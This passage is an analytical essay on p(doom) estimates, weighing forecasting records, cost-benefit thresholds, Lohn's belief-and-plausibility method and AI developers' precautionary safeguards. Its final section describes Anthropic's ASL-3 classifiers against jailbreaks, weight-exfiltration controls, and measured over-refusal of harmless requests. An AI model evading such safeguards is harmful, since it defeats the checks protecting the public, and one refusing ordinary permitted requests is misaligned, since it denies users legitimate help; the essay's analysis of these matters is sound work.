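This gives 160 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and 900 billion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor round these to a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that no one could ever detect the exaggeration.

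The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Much of the luck comes from F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, as rivals in a tournament do, most of the luck cancels out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1 percent, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison.

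A gross exaggeration is even easier to catch by checking calibration instead of average scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1 percent were correct, at least one of the events would have a 95 percent chance of happening, so the forecaster looks badly wrong when none does.

Such tests are becoming practical. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions, and that a program can cheaply answer thousands of questions about rare events. It adds that researchers don't yet know how much the forecasters' performance declines on less conventional questions. This is another form of Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection. Even perfect calibration on dam failures and volcanic eruptions would be weak evidence that a forecaster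 is well calibrated about human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range.

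The last of these points is weaker than the others. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who gives equal weight to one in a million and 2 percent should say about 1 percent. The mean is the figure needed to calculate an expected loss, even though it looks inflated beside the lower estimate.

### The replies

One reply is that people can state their confidence in an event that has no precedent, as Knight observed a century ago. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree, and say they object to these particular forecasts and their use in policy. But a government that rejects the forecasts still has to decide whether to act. If it refuses a measure that would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 percent, it has in effect judged that the risk is lower than that or that the measure is useless. It has also explained that judgement no better than the forecasters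 explained theirs.

A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty undermines low estimates as much as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be so sure of that when nobody can forecast the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and the reader proposed also requiring them to help if the danger is large.

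Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called her view techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts an optimist's figure near 0.015 percent. No reference class or theory supports that figure.

They answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they need only examine reasons why estimates might be too high. This is a political claim, which better forecasts could not settle. Someone who thinks people have a right not to have a deadly risk imposed on them would put the burden on the companies building the technology.

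Another reader raised a problem that affects everyone who states a p(doom). The chance that an asteroid will strike if people do nothing has a clear meaning. AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist without human activity, and developers work on controlling their products anyway in order to sell them. It is often unclear whether a p(doom) of 10 percent assumes that governments will act. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far. A minister deciding whether to pass a law needs to know the risk with the law and the risk without it, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide, but doesn't need to know the risk in a world without any precautions.

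### Who has been right about AI so far

Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who does rely on the tournament to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because earlier research had found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

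| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of later predictions with events and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

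Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent in September. AI researchers also seem to have underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

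So the advice to prefer superforecasters was wrong for AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor had named as a subject where forecasting could be useful to governments. It was not wrong in general, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, including ones on climate technology and weapons. The group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical member's, which is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that combining forecasts improves them. But combining forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares, and the forecasts on the AI questions had such an error.

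The milestones give little evidence that the AI experts' 3 percent for extinction is a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. They mainly concern the first step in Carlsmith's outline, whether people can build such systems, and provide much less evidence about whether those systems would seek power or whether people could stop them. A forecaster who expected rapid progress and no danger would have scored well on every line of the table.

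All four results reflect the same general advance in language models, so they are not separate successes. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Faster progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' figure severalfold. But even when both groups assume the technology will exist, the experts' figure is six times as high, and mathematics benchmarks will not resolve that remaining disagreement.

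### When a different number would change the decision

An estimate that varies this much can still be useful if the decision doesn't depend on the exact value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, that each life is valued at $1 million, and that each measure below would cut the risk by a tenth. The loss would be $8,000 trillion, so a measure is worth taking if it costs less than *p* × $800 trillion, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. All the probabilities except the first are real estimates, though they refer to slightly different catastrophes.

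| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit | $8 billion of safety research | $800 billion of testing and delays | $80 trillion halt to development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.8 billion | No | No | No |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $3 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | $24 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5% (researcher survey, median) | $40 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
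| 16.2% (researcher survey, mean) | $130 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The research is worth paying for at any probability above 1 in 100,000, and the testing at any probability above 1 in 1,000. A minister can decide on either without choosing between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. The threshold for the halt is 10 percent, so that decision depends on whether the minister uses the median or the mean of a single survey.

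The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as *p*. If a halt would remove half the risk, its threshold falls from 10 to 2 percent, and every estimate of 3 percent or more supports it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, no probability could justify them, and a higher p(doom) would be a stronger reason against them. Much of the public argument about p(doom) is actually about the share of the risk a measure would remove, which hardly anyone states.

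When a choice stays the same across all the credible estimates, the conclusion may be robust, or the speaker may have reached it regardless of the number. In the second case, the speaker is treating the mere possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify the measure. To find out which is true, one can ask the speaker to write down, before seeing any estimate, the measure's downsides, how much of the risk it would remove, and the probability below which they would give it up. If the conclusion is robust, there is such a threshold, and it lies below the credible range. If the speaker can't name one, or lowers it each time an estimate comes in lower than expected, the estimates aren't affecting the conclusion.

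The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different dangers to humanity. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differed eightfold, but both groups gave AI the largest share, so this recommendation holds despite their disagreement. It did not hold when the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers, because the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first.

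Anyone who calls a conclusion robust also has to defend the bottom of the range, because at one in a million every answer in the table is no. To reach one in a million using Carlsmith's five-step outline, a sceptic would have to assign about 6 percent to every step, including the step where people build the technology at all, or else treat a single step as almost impossible. Some tournament participants took the second approach, arguing that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. That is a serious objection to predictions of extinction, but a weaker one to predictions of a catastrophe that kills most people or takes power from them.

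### Numbers for restraint and against it

Hubinger's 10 percent is well above the thresholds for research and testing, so an argument for those measures would still hold if the true figure were a tenth as large. It is right at the threshold for a halt on these invented costs, and an advocate would have to say much more about what the halt would achieve. Ten years without extinction would barely test the estimate. Someone who said 10 percent would have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and someone who said zero would have given it 100 percent, so it would favour the sceptic by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

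The other side also uses numbers. Khan cited 15 percent when describing herself as an optimist, although in the table that probability would justify even the halt. She may have thought that such measures wouldn't work, but it seems more likely that she was expressing a mood and never used the figure in a calculation. LeCun put the probability at zero, which no evidence could raise and which would rule out every precaution, however minor. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is compatible with running an AI company only if he believes that the company lowers the risk or that the benefits outweigh it, and the percentage supports neither belief.

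Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Amoore's data derivative works similarly, since a border officer sees the score without the fragments behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer people to drop the numbers. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, and gave no probability. The two strongly disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness.

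Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but readers then can't tell what would change the signatories' minds. The same is true of opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Stopping would sacrifice much more than slowing, so a researcher could reasonably favour slowing at a 1 percent probability of catastrophe but stopping only at 20 percent.

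### "Even one percent is enough"

A common argument for restraint is that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough. This resembles Cheney's rule, but Cheney reportedly wanted to treat a 1 percent chance as a certainty, whereas someone making this argument can multiply the loss by 0.01. In the table, a 1 percent chance gives an expected benefit of $8 trillion, which is enough to justify the research and the testing but is only a tenth of the cost of the halt. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to say which measures a 1 percent chance would justify. If they would say the same of a one-in-a-billion chance, they are ignoring the probability and could use the argument to justify any measure.

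Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, including much higher spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. This makes them suspicious, because so much would follow from a number with so little support. They compare the more extreme version of the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss.

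The comparison is fair when the loss has no limit. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live. Counting a trillion people instead of eight billion, at $1 million each, makes the loss 125 times as large and lowers the threshold for the halt from 10 percent to 0.08 percent. If the number of future people is unlimited, any p(doom) above zero is enough to justify the halt.

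Pascal's critics replied that some other god might punish belief, and a similar objection applies to the argument for halting AI. A halt might leave the technology to a less careful country, or prevent AI from averting a different extinction. If both choices risk infinite losses, the calculation can't favor either, as with the museum guard and the second bomb.

The comparison to Pascal's wager is much weaker against an argument that counts only people alive today. Pascal needed an infinite reward because he wanted his argument to work for any chance, however small, but most of the estimates researchers give for AI catastrophe are not tiny. Five percent is closer to the odds that make people wear seat belts than to the odds of a miracle. Nobody knows whether that figure is right, so it makes sense to check which measures would still be worth taking if it were a hundred times too high. At 0.05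 percent, the research in the table is still worthwhile, but the testing and the halt are not.

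## A proposal to replace one probability with belief and plausibility

Two experts may both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent when one has weighed plenty of evidence on both sides and the other knows almost nothing and is guessing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts for more than one number so that policymakers can tell these cases apart. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University where Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow, published it in May 2026. The brief gives possibilistic reasoning a set of rules for calculating, which it usually lacks.

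Lohn separates randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what the faces show. Probability handles randomness well, but he argues that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe. He mentions a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. That figure describes the models' behaviour, but people don't know how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would defer to such advice.

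### A die with three hidden faces

Suppose someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. Lohn gives three different answers about whether the next roll will show a star:

- Belief = 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star.
- Probability = 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.
- Plausibility = 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars too.

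Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6. Seeing more faces narrows the gap between them. If a fourth face has a star, belief rises to 2/6, and if it is blank, plausibility falls to 3/6. Once you have seen all six faces, both equal the probability of rolling a star.

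These terms come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Lohn writes an expert's evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

A low belief in a claim therefore does not always mean a high belief in its opposite. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80 percent belief in Mustard's guilt but no belief in his innocence, because even an unreliable witness may have named the right man. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

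### The same belief behind a 250-fold disagreement

Lohn cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. He shows that both groups could still have the same belief. He converts a triplet to a probability with p = C/(C + N), which ignores I.

| Group | Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
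|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.001 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 0.25 |

If these were the real triplets, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Arguing further about how AI might kill people would then be a waste of time, and both sides should instead examine the reasons for thinking it won't.

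Lohn doesn't claim this is what the groups meant, and the study suggests otherwise. The precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction swayed the concerned group, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers that the concerned group would have a high C and the sceptics a high N. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which may reflect a different attitude to ignorance, but nobody asked a question that would measure it.

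### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two hypothetical experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. Suppose they assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent entirely to there being no catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If their evidence is independent, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | B: catastrophe, 0.2 | B: no catastrophe, 0.8 |
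|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe, 0.15** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| **A: no catastrophe, 0.85** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict totals 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71 (1 − 0.29) so that the total is 1 again. This gives 0.03/0.71 = 0.042 for catastrophe and 0.68/0.71 = 0.958 against, with no ignorance. Yager's rule keeps the agreed parts unchanged and counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief in catastrophe is then 3 percent and plausibility 32 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for both under Dempster's rule.

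The rules differ in how they interpret disagreement. Under Dempster's rule, two experts who contradict each other can't both be right, so the analyst discards the contradictory combinations and trusts the rest. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as a sign that the experts know less than they think. In a standard example associated with the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour, while another gives 99 percent to concussion and 1 percent to a tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.01 percent and assigns the remaining 99.99 percent to ignorance.

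How the analyst interprets the remaining 85 and 80 percent matters even more than the choice of rule. If the analyst treats it all as ignorance, the experts have no evidence against catastrophe and their assessments don't conflict. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats the remainder as certainty against catastrophe but thinks each expert is only 30 percent reliable. This analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, so the first expert's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

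| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

Combining expert estimates of 15 and 20 percent gives 4.2 percent, which may seem odd. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for updating probabilities, gives the same answer. But it does so only if the analyst starts from an even chance of catastrophe, so that any estimate below 50 percent counts as evidence against it. If both experts had instead started at 10 percent, and separate evidence had raised one to 15 and the other to 20, both estimates would count as evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would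 give about 28 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption for AI experts, who read many of the same papers. If ten experts each give catastrophe a 15 percent chance and the analyst treats the remaining 85 percent as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 80 percent. If the analyst instead treats the 85 percent as belief against catastrophe and uses Dempster's rule, the combined belief in catastrophe is about 1 in 34 million. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. For the two experts who are 30 percent reliable, it gives a belief of 5.2 percent and a plausibility of 75 percent. Lohn calls the variety of techniques and results "an important shortcoming".

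### What an expert's 25 percent could mean

The 250-fold example depends on the conversion p = C/(C + N). *The intersection probability* (2022), a paper on turning belief into probability, calls this kind of conversion a relative belief transform. It in effect assumes that what we don't know resembles what we do know. For the die, it assumes that a third of the hidden faces have stars, as a third of the visible ones do.

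An analyst could instead split the ignorance equally between the outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. Smets (2013), in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities*, defends equal splitting as the only "rational" conversion for someone who must decide. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) justifies it on the grounds that someone with no reason to expect one outcome more than another should treat them as equally likely.

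| Case | Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| No ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | about 0.50 |
| Some evidence for, none against | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 |
| Lohn's sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | about 0.25 |
| Lohn's concerned group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.25 | about 0.50 |

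The choice of conversion hardly matters for the die. With almost total ignorance it doubles the answer, because Lohn's conversion takes the ratio of evidence for and against from 0.4 percent of the total weight and applies it to the 99.6 percent that is uncommitted. His conversion also gives a catastrophe a probability of 100 percent whenever an expert has some evidence for it and none against, however weak that evidence is. For example, he offers [0.25, 0, 0.75] as one thing an expert might mean by "25 percent", but his formula would convert it to 100 percent.

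In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior, meaning a starting probability of 0.5. Combining [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] with that prior by Dempster's rule gives about 0.50, not the 0.25 he reports. A weakness of equal splitting is that its result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Under complete ignorance, it gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67 percent if the analyst splits "catastrophe" into extinction and permanent loss of control.

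Lohn's main point about the groups still holds if ignorance is split equally. Sceptics at [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and a concerned group at [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] would share a belief of 0.0005 but have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. However, an expert who splits ignorance equally and arrives at 25 percent must have an N of at least 0.5, which means claiming substantial evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Under Lohn's conversion, an expert could arrive at the same 25 percent with almost no evidence either way.

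An analyst therefore can't work out an expert's evidence from a single probability, and guessing a triplet would only add false detail. This strengthens Lohn's advice to keep asking for the probability and to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The analyst should also ask how the expert got from the evidence to the probability.

Estimates of belief and plausibility may be no more accurate than probabilities. Lohn accepts that both are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and says he aims to improve how people think and communicate about risk. Belief and plausibility may also be harder to check for calibration. If forecasters give each of a hundred comparable events a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent, almost any result is consistent with their forecasts.

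### Possibility theory and the rule of the maximum

Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade helped develop, departs further from probability. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, explains it for people who plan decades ahead. Each outcome gets a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must get 1, since something has to happen. For a group of outcomes:

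- Possibility = the highest possibility of any outcome in the group
- Necessity = 1 − the possibility of everything outside the group

In one of Ha-Duong's examples, futures *a*, *b* and *c* have possibilities of 0.4, 1 and 0.2. The possibility that either *a* or *c* happens is 0.4, the larger of the two, whereas probabilities would add up to 0.6. The necessity of *b* is 1 minus that 0.4, or 0.6.

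The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100 without saying how likely any part of that range was. Critics warned that readers would pick a scenario arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely, while others replied that nobody could give a reliable probability for events so far ahead. To address this problem, Ha-Duong proposes reading a possibility of 0.3 as "the probability is at most 0.3, and may be zero". Planners can then mark the extreme scenarios as less plausible without claiming to know their exact probabilities.

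Using the maximum stops people from making a danger look larger by describing it in more ways. Twenty stories about how AI might escape control, each with a possibility of 0.2, still have a combined possibility of 0.2. But if there were twenty independent dangers, each with a 20 percent probability, the maximum would not show that at least one was almost certain to happen. Possibility theory also can't record evidence on both sides, as a triplet can, because if a catastrophe has any necessity, the opposite outcome must have none. Ha-Duong adds that the theory makes it hard for planners to find the best decision by calculating expected values.

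### The dispute in climate science

Philosophers disagree about whether climate scientists should use probabilities, even though climate scientists have far more evidence than people who study AI catastrophe. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that nobody can make reliable probabilistic predictions about some systems, including the global climate, so scientists need a way to justify claims about what could happen. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, treats a possibility as verified once someone has shown it is consistent with background knowledge, and as falsified once someone has shown it is false. He also notes, following Hansson, that the choice of what to count as possible can affect the outcome as much as the choice of decision rule.

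Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that possibilities may be preferable in some cases but denies that they can replace probabilities in general. All models simplify, but some climate models from as early as the 1970s predicted the link between greenhouse gases and temperature well. Scientists use models to work out how much of past warming people caused. Dethier argues that if a model can show only what is possible, these studies could conclude only that people *possibly* caused a certain share.

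He adds that a list of possibilities based on existing models would tend to leave out the extremes. Even if the models were a random sample from the true distribution, scientists would need 14 models for an even chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 5 percent or less. A probability distribution gives at least some information about the extremes.

Katzav replies that his objection was that scientists often can't tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because the models themselves are the main tool for finding out. He never objected to models simplifying. When many models agree, they may share an error. Adding up their support makes a prediction look more probable, whereas under the rule of the maximum it stays only possible.

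Katzav also distinguishes unlikely dangers that scientists understand from dangers that they barely understand. Scientists can give a supervolcano eruption this century a low probability based on how rarely such eruptions have happened. Nobody yet knows whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica could add much to sea levels by 2100. Giving both the same low probability would hide this difference. Lohn's triplet would show it, with a high N for the volcano and a high I for the ice cliffs.

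Katzav nevertheless rejects Ha-Duong's reading of a possibility as an upper limit on probability. He criticises a sea-level study that assigned a possibility of 1 to a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100, and 0.34 or less to higher rises. The 0.34 came from an IPCC judgement that the range was at least 66 percent likely, so the study relied on the kind of probabilities that possibilists distrust. And no one planning coastal defences could treat an event that may have a 34 percent chance of happening as only partly possible.

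Dethier makes a good case against giving up probabilities throughout climate science, but his best evidence is a record of successful predictions, and there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Katzav's doubts therefore apply more strongly to AI, as does his standard that something like the actual circumstances must be able to bring a danger about. Ignorance alone doesn't meet that standard, but Lohn's method counts all ignorance towards plausibility.

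### Treating the harms of acting and not acting alike

Ignorance affects every option, including the cautious one. Hansson therefore puts arguments from mere possibility through two tests:

- **Alternative effects:** could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much?
- **Alternative causes:** could an equally serious harm come about just as plausibly without the action?

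One argument against nanotechnology was that it could lead to devices that control people's minds. Under the test of alternative effects, one also has to consider implants that would let disabled people regain control of their bodies. Another argument was that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. This argument fails the test of alternative causes, because almost any useful technology would do the same, including whatever people would develop instead.

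Hansson accepts that a mere possibility is sometimes enough reason to act. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it might be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop him, even if nobody has any reason to think it is. Nothing of value is lost if he puts it down. Research on particles that carry drugs to diseased organs is different. The particles might be toxic, but stopping the research might also prevent better cures.

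Lohn's brief covers the risk from AI but not the risk from measures against it. Applying Hansson's tests would require a second triplet for the harm a measure might do. Suppose nobody knows whether continuing to develop AI will cause a catastrophe, or whether a halt will cause one by leaving the technology to less careful people. Both triplets are then [0, 0, 1], and both catastrophes have a plausibility of 100 percent. Neither number is a reason to choose one course over the other. Hansson notes that such a tie only cancels the original argument and doesn't establish the opposite conclusion.

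### Ignorance makes plausibility rise

The main objection to Lohn's method is that the less anyone knows, the higher the plausibility. Plausibility equals 1 − N, so only evidence against a catastrophe can lower it, and failing to find evidence for one has no effect. A government with no evidence either way would have to rate a catastrophe 100 percent plausible.

Distrusting experts can have the same effect. Lohn's expert at [0.2, 0.8, 0] thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, and plausibility is 20 percent. An analyst who considers this expert only 30 percent reliable changes the triplet to [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], which raises plausibility to 76 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Under Lohn's method, someone could agree that the estimates are unreliable and present the higher plausibility as a stronger reason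 for restrictions.

Lohn anticipates this and does not seem troubled by it, writing that high degrees of ignorance "may lead to alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". He doesn't say how high plausibility must be to justify a measure, or how that threshold should depend on the measure's cost. If a government would act at 60 percent as well as at 99.7, it is treating possibility alone as enough reason to act. A minister may also hear "99.7 percent plausible" as "almost certain", although Lohn means only that there is very little evidence against the claim.

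In Lohn's defence, a minister who sees an honest triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows that the case for action rests almost entirely on ignorance, which a single probability would hide, and can decide whether that is good enough. In the earlier worked example, safety research was worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe was above 1 in 100,000, and a halt to development was worthwhile if it was above 10 percent. A belief of 0.1 percent is enough for the research, so the minister can approve it without relying on ignorance. For the halt, the belief is far below the threshold and the plausibility of 99.7 percent is far above it, so a minister could use the same expert's answers to argue for or against halting.

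## AI developers' safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out

A company about to release an AI model may not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each faced this uncertainty and added safeguards without finding that the danger was likely. In November 2026 Anthropic made a similar decision about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and said it had met a safety threshold because of what it expected future models to do.

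### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required them for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds, or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic therefore had to apply the protections unless it could show that a model was safe enough without them, even if it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

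Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Part of the evidence was a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave the plans an average score of 25 percent for people who had only the internet, 42 percent for those who also used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for those who used Opus 4. The margins of error were more than ten points either way.

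Anthropic released the two models on the same day but, according to their system card, put Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic's previous model had not needed ASL-3 either. A company that acted on bare possibility would have applied ASL-3 to all three, since nobody could prove that Sonnet 4 would never help a weapon-maker. Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4 needed protections stronger than ASL-3 and ruled that out. Its decision therefore depended on evidence both for and against stronger protections, although Anthropic never said what probability of danger counts as "sufficiently far below".

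The protections had two parts. Classifiers scanned users' requests and the model's replies and blocked a narrow range of material about weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a long series of forbidden questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying out the very large weights would take long enough for somebody to notice.

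Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. It had measured both effects in early 2025 on an earlier version, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, used 23.7 percent more computing, and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. That is 3,800 wrong refusals per million harmless requests. If one request in a million came from a weapon-maker, nearly every block would be a mistake, as with the museum scanner. But wrongly refusing to answer a biology student does far less harm than wrongly detaining someone or firing a missile. Anthropic's current policy also lets trusted users apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

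### OpenAI and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as having "high" capability for biological risk. The threshold for that rating was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had chosen "a precautionary approach".

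This wording leaves the probability more open than Anthropic's does. Someone who lacks definitive evidence might think the danger 2 percent or 90 percent likely, and OpenAI did not say how likely it thought the danger was. The outside group SecureBio ran biological tests on the product, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that the product appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. A few weeks later, OpenAI used almost the same sentence to explain how it treated gpt-5-thinking. Repeating it was reasonable if the evidence was still unclear, but readers could not tell whether the newer model had come closer to the threshold.

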